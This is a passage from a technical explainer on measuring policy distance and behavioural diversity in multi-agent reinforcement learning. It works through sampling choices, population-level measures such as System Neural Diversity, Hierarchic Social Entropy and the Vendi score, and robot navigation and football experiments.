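That argument is weaker for specialists with separate networks. If a goalkeeper has trained only near its own goal, the striker's observations from the other end of the pitch are unfamiliar to it. Part of the distance between the two players may come from the goalkeeper's undefined behaviour on those observations. Random starting positions, which Bettini and colleagues use in their navigation task, reduce the problem because every agent experiences most places.

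Rollouts also vary from one run to the next. Successive steps of a rollout resemble each other, so several short rollouts usually give a better estimate than one long rollout with the same total number of steps. Computation grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, but the error shrinks only with the square root of that number. If the estimate from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging four independent rollouts reduces it to 0.1, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. More rollouts also can't fix a poor choice of situations. If a team never meets a blocked door, a thousand rollouts won't show how its members would handle one.

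Bettini and colleagues collect new rollouts for every measurement, so the sample changes along with the policies. If the distance falls during training, the agents may have become more alike, or they may just be spending more time in situations where they always acted alike. Running successive versions of the policies on one fixed set of observations would separate these explanations. Hu and colleagues draw on a pool of trajectories from training, which may keep some older situations in the sample. To compare whole populations, McKee and colleagues pool states from episodes simulated within each population, so that neither alone determines the sample.

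### A fixed outside partner

Members of a pool may never act together, so they have no rollouts in common. An alternative is to pair each of them with the same outsider. This is how the ad hoc teamwork benchmark uses its randomly acting partner. The share of states in which two policies choose different actions is their *Hamming distance*, which for *N* sampled states is:

$$d_H(\pi_A,\pi_B)=1-\frac1N\sum_{s}\mathbb 1\{\pi_A(s)=\pi_B(s)\}$$

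The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. The comparison checked whether the hand-written policies used as test partners differed from the learned policies used as training partners. Distances between the two groups typically exceeded 0.5, so the policies chose different actions in most of the sampled states. This supports the claim that the benchmark's test partners are new to the agents, but 0.5 is hard to interpret alone. For comparison, two players choosing uniformly at random among the game's six actions would be 0.83 apart.

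The formula also assumes that a policy always picks the same action in the same state. Robot A goes, waits or backs up with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If its actions were drawn at random, A would be 0.34 away from an exact copy of itself, because two independent draws differ with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. Always taking a learned policy's most probable action avoids this problem. It is harder to avoid for the hand-written policies, because some of them have a built-in chance of idling or making a mistake.

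A random partner is the same for every policy, but it plays badly. In the benchmark's main experiment, random players averaged zero points or less with the two least capable hand-written families in all six familiar kitchens. In two of those kitchens they averaged less than one point with every hand-written family, compared with 35 to 40 points for the most capable family in the other four. Such rollouts probably contain few finished dishes, so a difference in how two policies serve food would barely affect the measured distance. The learned policies may also be responding to unfamiliar situations, since they last played with such an inept partner early in training. A competent partner from outside the pool would be better for predicting how the pool will treat a competent newcomer.

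### When a rare situation decides the outcome

All these samples weight situations by how often they occur, which can be very different from how much they matter. Suppose two robots make opposite choices at doorways and identical choices everywhere else. If 1 state in 100 is a doorway, their average total variation distance is (1 × 1 + 99 × 0)/100 = 0.01. Two other robots with a total variation distance of 0.02 in every state would have an average distance twice as large, although the difference between them may never affect anything.

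A weighted average can reverse this ranking:

$$d_w(i,j)=\frac{\sum_o w(o)\,D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid o),\pi_j(\cdot\mid o)\big)}{\sum_o w(o)}$$

If the doorway has weight 99 and each of the other 99 states has weight 1, the doorway robots are 99/198 = 0.5 apart. The jittery robots are still 0.02 apart.

The weights are hard to choose. Weighting each state by what is at stake there, such as the gap in expected return between the best and worst actions, would make the distance between two policies depend on a third policy, because the stakes at a doorway depend on what the other robot does. This weighting would also hide differences that don't affect the score with current partners but would with new ones. A simpler safeguard is to report the largest distances alongside the average, with the observations that produced them.

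Whatever the weights are, they should be the same for every pair of agents. Suppose we compare robot A with C and C with B only in corridors, but A with B only at doorways. The distances could then be 0, 0 and 1, which violates the triangle inequality even if *D* satisfies it.

Bettini and colleagues report a case of dilution. Two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, must cross a wall with a large gap and a small one. They need different policies only while they line up with the gaps, and can act alike the rest of the time. Their measured diversity fell during training, although the task required different behaviour at the gaps throughout training. Bettini and colleagues attribute the fall to how briefly the robots need to differ. Diversity was measured on new rollouts each time, so a change in where the robots spent their time may also have contributed.

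### Agents that share a network

Agents that share a network can act differently because they receive different inputs, even though their policies would show no difference on any observation given to both. Bettini and colleagues call this *behavioural typing* in their multi-robot paper. Typing is *explicit* if it relies on the identity numbers described earlier, and *inferred* if the network responds to other cues that distinguish the agents, such as position or speed.

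In one example, a heavy robot and a light one move along a line, and each observes the other's speed. The team's reward increases with the speed of its faster robot and decreases with the energy the team uses. The best plan is for the light robot to move fast while the heavy one stays still. If the robots share a network, they must push equally hard when both are at rest. The same push moves the light robot faster, so a moment later their observations differ, and the network can give the slower robot a different action.

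Inferred typing can also work for robots with identical bodies. Bettini and colleagues placed two of them at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for one, with recesses in the middle. Robots that shared a network learned to use their relative positions and velocities to decide which should give way. They needed about 300 rounds of training, compared with 20 for robots with separate networks, and sensor noise easily disrupted the learned behavior.

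The policy distance in such a team is zero because the same network turns the same observation into the same action probabilities, even though one robot pulls into a recess while the other drives through. The distance is also zero when a shared network is used in the task with two gaps, where it fails completely. The robots' observations in that task don't depend on their sizes, so the network has no basis for sending the smaller robot to the smaller gap. A team can therefore have a distance of zero whether it has divided up the work or is unable to.

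A possible remedy is to compare the actions two agents take at the same moment, each responding to its own observation. This would detect the division of labour in the corridor, but it would also count two robots with identical policies as different merely because one has a wall in front of it. It is therefore better used alongside the ordinary distance than in place of it.

### Roles that change hands

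So far each agent has kept one policy for the whole episode. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents that swap policies halfway through. Suppose one starts with robot A's probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other with B's (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). By the end, both have used each policy for half the episode, so both have the time-averaged policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The distance between these averages is 0, although the agents were 0.7 apart at every moment.

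The error comes from averaging the policies before comparing them. Measuring the distance at each moment and then averaging gives 0.7. Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that System Neural Diversity, the mean distance over all pairs of agents, gives the right answer when applied moment by moment. The example therefore shows a problem with requiring one policy per agent more than a flaw in pairwise distances.

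Their own measure, *Neural Manifold Diversity* (NMD), drops the link between policies and agents. It belongs to a system in which the whole team shares a network, and a second network supplies small adjustments to its weights. An agent receives a new adjustment, and so a new policy, only when an *event* occurs, such as a door opening or a teammate disappearing. NMD collects *M* policies in use across many copies of the environment running in parallel. It then averages the distance over all pairs of policies and over the set *O* of recorded observations:

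$$\widehat{\mathrm{NMD}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)\,|O|}\sum_{m<n}\ \sum_{o\in O}W_2\big(\pi_m(o),\pi_n(o)\big)$$

A team that swaps roles and a team with fixed roles get the same score if they use the same policies. This is useful when it doesn't matter who does what, but it prevents NMD from identifying specialists.

NMD can also be high when a team has no division of labour. Suppose that in half the parallel environments every agent follows A's policy, and in the other half every agent follows B's. The distance between teammates is always 0, but about half of all pairs drawn across the environments consist of one A and one B, so with total variation as the distance the average would be about 0.35. NMD is better understood as a measure of a team's overall range of behaviour than of the variety among teammates at a given time.

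Büchi and colleagues tested NMD in a system that holds diversity at a chosen level during training. Replacing NMD with System Neural Diversity lowered the median completion rate from 96% to 85% in a navigation task and from 98% to 90% in a task where agents must spread out to different targets. In a third task, pushing a package, the medians were almost equal, but only three of five training runs succeeded with System Neural Diversity, compared with all five with NMD. These results suggest that NMD makes training more reliable in this system. They are weak evidence about role swapping, because the comparison left out the task designed to require it. In that task, an agent holds down a plate to keep a door open for its teammates, and one of them must then hold down a second plate so that the first agent can follow.

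### Memory and mismatched inputs

Agents with memory can act differently on the same observation. A hand-written cook in the ad hoc teamwork benchmark keeps a belief about the current recipe and can press a button to check it. Two copies of this cook standing in the same spot may fetch different ingredients if only one has pressed the button. The learned cooks also have memory, because they use a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. For such agents, the formula's π(*s*) is incomplete unless it also specifies what the agent remembers.

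One solution is to give both agents the same history from the start of an episode and compare their next actions at each step, but a history also reflects the actions of whoever produced it. For example, an agent that always checks the recipe first would have to continue from a history in which nobody checked, and its network may not have been trained on such histories. Using histories from both agents at least avoids favouring either. In their 2025 method, Hu and colleagues shuffle the recorded data so that the functions they learn don't depend on history. This simplifies the comparison but removes the order of events, which may be what distinguishes two agents with memory.

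Agents with different sensors can't always receive the same observation. The multi-agent policy distance of Hu and colleagues can handle different action spaces, and it pads observations to the same size, but padding doesn't give them the same meaning. For example, the fifth number might be a drone's speed but a ground robot's distance to the nearest wall. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that padding also becomes difficult when observations combine different kinds of data. One could instead put both agents in the same state of the world and let each use its own sensors. The resulting distance would include differences in what the agents can sense as well as in how they respond.

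## How do pairwise distances become a measure of the whole population?

Measuring the policy distance between every two agents in a population gives a *distance matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each agent. The matrix for four agents contains six distinct distances, and the one for 100 agents contains 4,950. Researchers usually reduce the matrix to a single number, and the ways of doing so can rank the same populations differently. Consider three populations of four agents:

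- In the *all-different* population, every pair of agents is 1 apart.
- The *two-pairs* population consists of two pairs of identical agents, and the pairs are 1.5 apart.
- In the *one-outlier* population, three agents are identical and the fourth is 2 away from them.

The six distances add up to 6 in every case, so the mean distance is always 1. But if a random agent breaks down, the all-different population always loses a behaviour, the one-outlier population loses one a quarter of the time, and the two-pairs population never loses one.

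### The average over pairs

Bettini and colleagues define System Neural Diversity (SND) as the mean distance over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

Expected action variation, which McKee and colleagues use for pools, is the same kind of average with total variation as the distance.

SND has two properties that are easy to prove. First, if every pair of agents is the same distance *x* apart, SND equals *x* for any number of agents. The sum has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 terms, all equal to *x*, and the factor in front divides the sum by the number of terms.

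The second property concerns duplicates. Suppose *n* agents form *c* groups of equal size, with identical agents inside each group and a distance of *x* between any two groups. There are *c*(*c* − 1)/2 pairs of groups, and each contributes (*n*/*c*)² pairs of agents at distance *x*. All other distances are zero, so

$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{c(c-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{n^2}{c^2}\cdot x=x\,\frac{n(c-1)}{c(n-1)}$$

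For the two-pairs population, this gives 1.5 × 4/(2 × 3) = 1, as it should. If the number of groups is fixed, SND falls as the groups grow. It equals *x* when each group has one agent and approaches *x*(*c* − 1)/*c* as the groups get larger.

The formula holds only if all groups grow together. Adding a single duplicate can raise SND. If the one-outlier population gains a second copy of its outlier, six of the ten pairs are 2 apart and SND rises from 1 to 1.2. A rise in SND therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a new behaviour has appeared, since a rare one may have become more common.

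SND also doesn't show which agents are responsible for the variety. Bettini and colleagues suggest adding up an agent's row of the matrix to find its share of the total. The outlier's share is one half, and each of its three teammates has a share of one sixth. In the other two populations, every agent's share is one quarter.

A population with little variety can also have a high mean distance. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) considers 16 points in a unit square. The mean distance is largest, at 0.91, when there are four points in each corner. A configuration that most people would call more diverse has a mean distance of only 0.71. Training a pool of partners to maximise the mean distance might therefore produce several copies of a few extreme policies.

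### Groups at every threshold

Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE), which Tucker Balch introduced in 2000 for groups of robots, starts from clusters of similar agents. For a threshold *l*, agents no more than *l* apart belong to the same cluster. If cluster *h* contains a share *p*ₕ of the agents, the Shannon entropy of the grouping is

$$E(l)=-\sum_h p_h\log_2 p_h$$

This is 0 for a single cluster, 1 for two equal clusters and 2 for four. HSE adds up the entropy over all thresholds, which avoids having to choose one:

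$$\mathrm{HSE}=\int_0^\infty E(l)\,dl$$

The all-different population has four clusters, with an entropy of 2, until the threshold reaches 1, so its HSE is 2 × 1 = 2. The two-pairs population has two equal clusters, with an entropy of 1, up to a threshold of 1.5, so its HSE is 1.5. The one-outlier population has clusters of three and one, with an entropy of about 0.81, up to a threshold of 2, so its HSE is about 1.62. This is higher than the two-pairs population's HSE because the outlier's greater distance outweighs the lower entropy of the uneven split.

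For *c* equal clusters that are all *x* apart, HSE is *x* log₂ *c*. It therefore grows with the number of distinct behaviours, even if the distance between them stays the same, but doesn't depend on how many agents share each behaviour. Bettini and colleagues compared SND and HSE in their navigation task, using the Wasserstein distance for both. In the first test, every robot had its own destination. As the team grew from two robots to eight, SND changed little, from 1.51 to 1.43, while HSE rose from 1.51 to 5.21.

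The second test always had two destinations, each assigned to half of the team. The "predicted" rows below come from the two formulas for equal groups, with *x* set to the distance measured for two robots.

| Number of robots | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SND, measured | 1.49 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SND, predicted | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| HSE, measured | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
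| HSE, predicted | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

SND followed its formula closely. HSE should have stayed constant, but it rose because robots with the same destination had slightly different policies. At very low thresholds, each of these robots forms its own cluster, which adds a little entropy, and this effect grows with the size of the team.

HSE also depends on the rule for when an agent can join a cluster, though the three example populations don't show this. Suppose three agents lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1, the middle agent is close enough to both others, but they are too far from each other. If an agent can join a cluster by being close to any member, all three merge at this threshold and HSE is 1.58. If it has to be close to every member, the last merger happens at a threshold of 2 and HSE is 2.50. Published HSE values are comparable only if they were computed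 with the same rule.

Unequal distances probably also affected the first test. Eight robots that were all 1.43 apart would have an HSE of 1.43 × 3 = 4.29. The entropy of eight robots can't exceed 3, so an HSE of 5.21 means that some clusters were still separate at thresholds above 1.7.

### Effective numbers from ecology

Ecologists have long had to describe the variety of a community with a single number. A common choice is the *Hill number* of order *q*, calculated from the share *p*ₕ of each species:

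$$D_q=\Big(\sum_h p_h^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A Hill number is an *effective number* of species, the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. Order 0 is the number of species. Order 1, defined as a limit, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy with natural logarithms. Order 2 is one divided by the probability that two random individuals belong to the same species. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) describes this number as the average number of pairs one must draw to find a match. If identical agents count as one species, the one-outlier population contains 2 species at order 0 but only 1.6 effective species at order 2, because higher orders give less weight to rare species.

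Bettini and colleagues object that Hill numbers require a fixed list of species, while policies vary continuously. Hill numbers also don't depend on how different the species are, so a community of two nearly identical beetle species gets the same score as one of a beetle and a whale.

*Rao's quadratic entropy* is a measure that does take distances into account. It is the average distance between two random draws from the population, where both draws may pick the same individual:

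$$\mathrm{Rao}=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,d(i,j)$$

If all *n* agents have equal weight, Rao's measure is SND multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n*, because SND leaves out the pairing of each agent with itself. For *c* equal groups at distance *x* from one another, Rao's measure is *x*(*c* − 1)/*c*, however many agents each group contains. SND's sensitivity to duplicates therefore comes entirely from leaving out self-pairings, and it mostly disappears in large populations. With two equal groups, SND falls from *x* to 0.67*x* as the population grows from two agents to four. It falls only from 0.505*x* towards 0.5*x* as the population grows indefinitely from 100 agents.

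Leinster and Cobbold combined the two ideas in 2012 by adding similarities to the Hill numbers. Their measure requires a matrix *Z* in which 1 means that two species are identical and 0 that they have nothing in common. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a formula for obtaining similarities from distances, with a scaling factor *u*:

$$Z_{ij}=e^{-u\,d(i,j)},\qquad D_q^Z=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

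Here (*Zp*)ᵢ is the average similarity between agent *i* and a random member of the population, which may be *i* itself. At order 2, the expression is one divided by the average similarity between two random members. *Spread* (2012) notes that the result lies between 1 and the number of species, and that the ordinary Hill numbers are the special case in which all species are infinitely far apart.

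Suppose *u* is 1. In the two-pairs population, half of all draws match exactly and the other half have a similarity of *e*^(−1.5), about 0.22. The average is 0.61, so the effective number is 1/0.61, or about 1.64. The effective number is 1.90 for the all-different population and 1.48 for the one-outlier population.

HSE ranks the one-outlier population above the two-pairs population, but this measure reverses the order. HSE increases in proportion to distance, so moving two clusters from 1.5 to 2 apart raises it by a third. The same move reduces their similarity only from 0.22 to 0.14, too little to outweigh the extra identical pair in the one-outlier population.

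The ranking also depends on the order *q*. In the two-pairs population, every agent has the same average similarity to the rest, so the score is 1.64 at every order. The one-outlier population scores 1.67 at order 0, 1.56 at order 1 and 1.48 at order 2. It is slightly more diverse than the two-pairs population when rare behaviours have the greatest weight, and less diverse when common ones do. Both rankings are valid, and the choice depends on how the population will be used. For a pool of training partners, a low order is suitable if the newcomer must be ready for rare partners, and a high order if its typical partner matters most.

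These scores have the disadvantage of depending on *u*, which sets how far apart two policies must be to count as distinct. Multiplying all distances by 100 without changing *u*, for example by recording speeds in centimetres instead of metres, would change the three order-2 scores to 4, 2 and 1.6. It would also multiply SND and HSE by 100, but comparisons between populations would stay the same. At order 2, these three populations have the same ranking for any *u*, but the ranking of other populations can depend on *u*.

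#### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, derive another effective number from the *eigenvalues* of the similarity matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its main directions. Once each entry is divided by *n*, the eigenvalues λ add up to 1 and can stand in for the shares of species:

$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

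The Vendi score is 1 if all agents are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. It has an advantage over the mean distance because it grows in proportion to the number of completely different behaviours. Going from four equally common behaviours of this kind to eight doubles the score, but raises the average dissimilarity (including self-pairings) only from 0.75 to 0.875. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to the skills that reinforcement-learning agents acquire, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other orders.

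With the same similarities as before, the Vendi score is 3.36 for the all-different population, 1.95 for two-pairs and 1.74 for one-outlier. The all-different score is far above the 1.90 from Leinster and Cobbold's formula, although both are effective numbers computed from the same matrix. Part of the reason is that the eigenvalues depend on the squares of the similarities. Squaring a similarity of 0.37 gives only 0.14, so moderately similar agents count as nearly distinct. An "effective number of agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula and scaling factor produced it.

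The score makes sense only if none of the eigenvalues are negative, and *e*^(−*ud*) doesn't guarantee this for every metric. Negative eigenvalues can occur with as few as five agents, so it is worth checking for them before using the score on policy distances.

### Duplicates, gaps and what a good measure should do

The *determinant* of the similarity matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. It is 0.53 for the all-different population and zero for the other two, because any exact duplicate makes it zero. Separately trained networks are almost never exactly alike, so in practice near-copies make the determinant tiny instead of zero. If the identical agents in the two-pairs population were 0.01 apart, it would be about 0.0004. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* used a determinant when training a population, where this sensitivity is helpful because a single pair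 of near-copies brings the score close to zero. The same sensitivity makes the determinant a poor choice for comparing teams that need backups.

The minimum distance is better for finding duplicates, but it depends on only one pair. Four agents that are all 0.1 apart have a higher minimum than the two-pairs population, although their behaviour is much less varied. Averaging each agent's distance to its nearest neighbour uses more of the matrix. This average is 1 for the all-different population, 0.5 for the one-outlier population, and 0 for the two-pairs population, where every agent has an exact duplicate.

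*Coverage* is the extent to which a population fills the space of possible behaviours. A simple way to measure it is to find the size of the largest set of agents that are all more than *t* apart. With *t* = 0.5, the count is four for the all-different population and two for each of the others. With *t* = 1.2, the all-different population falls to one while the others stay at two, so it drops from first place to last. Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that computing this count is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large population.

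The count can't show which behaviours are missing, because the matrix contains only distances between agents that are present. Finding gaps requires an outside reference, such as a list of policies that a newcomer might meet, so that one can measure how many of those policies have a close neighbour in the pool. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) could do something similar because it placed simulated people in a space defined by questionnaire answers, then measured coverage of that space and the size of its largest empty region. It also used the minimum and average distances and two other measures, so that a population couldn't score well by exploiting the weakness of a single measure.

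#### Three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for any measure of diversity in a population of fixed size:

1. *Monotonicity*: increasing any distance, without reducing another, increases diversity.
2. *Uniqueness*: replacing an agent that has no duplicate with a copy of another agent reduces diversity.
3. *Continuity*: small changes in distance cause only small changes in diversity.

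None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three. The mean distance fails uniqueness, as the square with piled-up corners shows, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure fails it too. The minimum distance, the determinant and the Vendi score fail both monotonicity and uniqueness. In an example with three similarities, raising one of them from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312, even though the agents became more alike.

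Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all the axioms, but both are NP-hard. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a more practical one for points in ordinary Euclidean space. Each point gets a mound of volume 1, highest at the point itself, and diversity is the volume that all the mounds fill together. Duplicates add nothing because their mounds coincide. For two distinct points at distance *r*, the volume is

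$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

where σ sets the width of the mounds. Ban and colleagues give exact algorithms for up to three dimensions and a fast approximation for higher ones. Average policy distances don't always correspond to points in Euclidean space, however, so their guarantees don't automatically apply to a policy-distance matrix.

With σ = 1, the mounds of the two-pairs population fill a volume of 1.60 and those of the one-outlier population 1.71. The one-outlier population scores higher because its two behaviours are farther apart, and only that distance affects the score. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that a diversity measure with uniqueness and continuity can't depend on which agents have duplicates, so it must give two clusters of 50 agents the same score as a cluster of 99 and one outlier at the same distance.

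That is reasonable for a list of search results, where a second copy is useless. It is much less reasonable for a team in which a second goalkeeper might replace an injured one, or for a pool in which 99 of 100 partners behave alike. Failing the uniqueness axiom is therefore not enough to disqualify a measure of agent populations. The values for the three populations show how much depends on this choice:

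| Measure | All different | Two pairs | One outlier | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SND | 1 | 1 | 1 | comparing average difference across team sizes |
| HSE | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.62 | counting groups and how far apart they are |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.48 | the variety among randomly drawn partners |
| Vendi score | 3.36 | 1.95 | 1.74 | counting roughly distinct behaviours |
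| Determinant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | keeping duplicates out of a pool |
| Minimum distance | 1 | 0 | 0 | checking for duplicates |

#### A test on text

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections of 10,000 points. They separated diversity into *variety* (the number of categories), *balance* (how evenly the points are spread over them) and *disparity* (how far apart the categories are). They then changed one at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Some collections were artificial, and others were Wikipedia sentences that a language model had converted into points.

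No measure responded to only one of the three components. The mean distance did well on the artificial collections, but its average correlation with the correct order was about half as high on real sentences. The Vendi score and two other measures did better on all three components. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance at all.

This is a good reason to report a second measure alongside SND, but not to abandon SND. The results for the mean distance changed considerably with the language model used, and they may differ for neural-network policies. A team of four robots is also much smaller than a collection of 10,000 sentences, so one can look at every distance between the robots.

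### Reading the matrix itself

The matrix of pairwise distances shows which agents resemble each other, which a single number can't do. In Bettini and colleagues' navigation task, robots with the same destination formed blocks of near-zero distances in the matrix. In larger populations, sorting the rows to put similar agents next to each other makes such blocks easier to see. A tree of clusters, in which the height of each branch shows the distance at which two clusters merge, gives the same information without requiring a single threshold.

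Listing the specialists, however, requires choosing a distance threshold. The distance between two agents trained separately for the same job is a useful guide because it shows how much policies differ for reasons unrelated to their roles. Clusters no further apart than this probably don't represent different jobs.

The merging rule again matters. If an agent can join a cluster by being close to just one member, a chain of agents at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 forms a single cluster at a threshold of 0.5, although its ends are 1.2 apart. Requiring closeness to every member would split the chain, somewhat arbitrarily, into two pairs. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) chooses which cluster to examine more closely by calculating the diversity within each one. It splits the most diverse cluster, then recalculates the diversity of the whole classification.

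### Sampling the pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, which is a problem if training software has to recalculate SND constantly. *Graph-SND* reduces the work by averaging over only some of the pairs. It represents the agents as points in a graph, joins the chosen pairs by edges, and takes a weighted average of the distances along those edges:

$$\mathrm{SND}_G=\frac{\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}w_{ij}\,d(i,j)}{\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}w_{ij}}$$

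*E* is the set of edges and *w* their weights. If the graph contains every pair with equal weight, the result is exactly SND.

To estimate SND more cheaply, one can include each pair at random with probability *p*. There are two ways to turn the sample into an estimate. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each sampled distance by *p* to make up for the pairs left out:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}\frac{d(i,j)}{p}$$

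It is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals SND on average over many samples. Each pair contributes *d*/*p* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages out to *d*. But any one estimate depends on how many pairs happen to be sampled. If all distances are 1 and the sample contains 60 pairs instead of the expected 50, the estimate is 1.2, while the simple mean of the sampled distances is 1. The simple mean's only disadvantage is that it is undefined if the sample is empty.

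The simple mean also has an error bound. If no distance exceeds *D*max and the sample contains *m* pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\big|\mathrm{SND}_G-\mathrm{SND}\big|\le D_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The bound depends on the number of sampled pairs but not on the number of agents. Sampling 738 pairs is enough to be 95% sure that the error is below 5% of the largest possible distance. That is more than the number of pairs among 30 agents, but only 0.6% of the 124,750 pairs among 500.

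In a timing test with 500 agents, sampling a tenth of the pairs cut the average time per calculation from 15.5 seconds to 1.55 seconds. In a training run with 100 agents, the sampled value stayed close to full SND throughout. Sampling is of little use for small teams. Ten agents have only 45 pairs, so a 10% sample contains four or five. In a test with ten trained agents, where distances could range from 0 to 1, estimates from samples of this size were off by more than 0.05 in 63% of draws. Even with 50 agents, sampling saved at most a few per cent of total training time, because running the simulations and updating the networks took far longer than calculating SND.

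Sampling is also unsuitable for finding duplicates. If a population contains exactly one pair of identical agents, a 10% sample of pairs has a 90% chance of missing it.

#### When the graph is fixed

The graph can also be fixed in advance, for example by joining robots that communicate or are near each other. The average then covers only those pairs. In the two-pairs population, if the edges join each agent to its twin, SND_G is 0, although full SND is 1. If the edges instead join each agent to a member of the other pair, SND_G is 1.5, even though the policies are the same.

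A fixed graph is therefore the right choice if only differences between connected agents matter, for example when checking whether neighbouring robots have divided up their work. But it gives a misleading estimate of full SND if the connections are related to behaviour. They often will be, since robots with the same job are likely to work near each other and may have the most reason to communicate.

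A fixed graph can approximate full SND if its edges are chosen independently of behaviour. *Graph-SND* tests random graphs in which every agent has the same number of edges. With 500 agents and nine edges per agent, the graphs contained only 2,250 pairs, but their averages were within 0.13% of full SND. The proven worst-case guarantee for a fixed graph is much weaker. It also relies on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't hold for KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence.

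## What do the distances reveal about a team that its reward does not?

Teams can earn the same reward with very different amounts of specialisation. In the navigation task, Bettini and colleagues gave teams of four robots between one and four distinct destinations. Robots and destinations started each episode at random positions. Every robot observed where all the destinations were and earned a reward for getting closer to its own. Two policies could therefore differ mainly in which destination they headed for.

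Bettini and colleagues trained each kind of team five times. All four kinds reached the same reward, but SND, the average policy distance, was lower for teams with fewer destinations. A simple calculation gives the pattern to expect if robots with the same destination are 0 apart and all others are *x* apart:

| Distinct destinations | Who shares one | Pairs that differ | Expected SND |
|---|---|---|---|
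| 4 | nobody | 6 of 6 | *x* |
| 3 | robots 1 and 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.83*x* |
| 2 | robots 1, 2 and 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5*x* |
| 1 | all four | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The distance matrices recovered these groups. The test was easy because the experimenters had decided in advance which agents should resemble each other, but it confirms that the measure can detect a known division of labour that the reward does not show.

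Bettini and colleagues suggest that if SND is close to zero, the next training run should use shared weights. This is good advice for robots with a common destination, but it is riskier in general. A value near zero shows only that the current policies are nearly interchangeable, and the best policies may be more varied if the agents have failed to find roles that they need. For example, five footballers who all chase the ball have a low SND, and sharing their weights would make it harder for one of them to become a goalkeeper.

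### Differences that matter only briefly

Reward and the distance between the robots' policies moved in opposite directions in a task where two joined robots of different sizes cross a wall with two gaps. The gaps and the robots started in random order, and the robots had to match a target position on the other side. Each robot observed its own velocity, both gaps and the target, and received its teammate's position and velocity through communication.

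In three training runs of each kind, robots with separate policies learned to cross and robots with a shared policy never did. The successful teams' SND still fell, which Bettini and colleagues attribute to the robots needing to differ only briefly.

The average distance can fall even as the robots specialise more sharply. Suppose two untrained robots are 1 apart in every situation. After training, they are 2 apart during the tenth of the episode when they line up, and 0 apart otherwise. SND has dropped from 1 to 0.2, even though the difference that gets them through the wall has doubled. Computing the distance separately for the steps before and after the wall would test this explanation. If it is right, the distance should stay high before the wall and approach zero after it.

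The shared policy failed because the robots' observations didn't reveal their sizes, so a shared network that also received each robot's size might have succeeded. The experiment shows that the team needed some way to tell its members apart, which separate weights provided.

### Equal reward, unequal performance in noise

Bettini and colleagues also built a version with physically identical robots and a single gap. The bar carried an off-centre weight, so the same push had different effects at its two ends. The robots had to turn the bar and pass through the gap one behind the other. Teams with shared and separate policies both reached the maximum reward, again in three training runs each. The separate policies had an SND well above zero, which raises the question of whether the difference was useful.

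Bettini and colleagues froze the trained policies and added uniform random noise between −δ and δ to everything the robots observed. Each team played 50 episodes at each of ten values of δ from 0 to 2. The team with separate policies lost less reward as the noise increased, and the differences were clear in a statistical test at high noise levels.

This is probably because the shared policy relied on inferred typing, as in the earlier corridor example, so noise could make a robot mistake its role as well as its position. A robot with its own network has its role built into the weights.

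A football experiment in the group's 2024 paper points to the same weakness without any noise. The five players were a big, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders, and small, fast attackers. All had trained from the same starting formation. When the experimenters lined them up in random order, players with different policies kept their roles. Players with a shared policy all followed the same strategy, because they had been inferring their roles from their starting positions.

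These results are a good reason to avoid roles that depend on fragile cues. They do not show that a larger policy distance gives more protection, because they compare two kinds of network rather than a range of distances. A useful control for the noise test would be a shared network that receives a noise-free identity number. If it did as well as the separate networks, reliable information about roles would explain the result.

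The statistical test uses episodes as its samples, so a low p-value means only that these particular trained policies perform differently. Three training runs of each kind are too few to show how often newly trained teams would have the same gap.

### A skill that the reward hid

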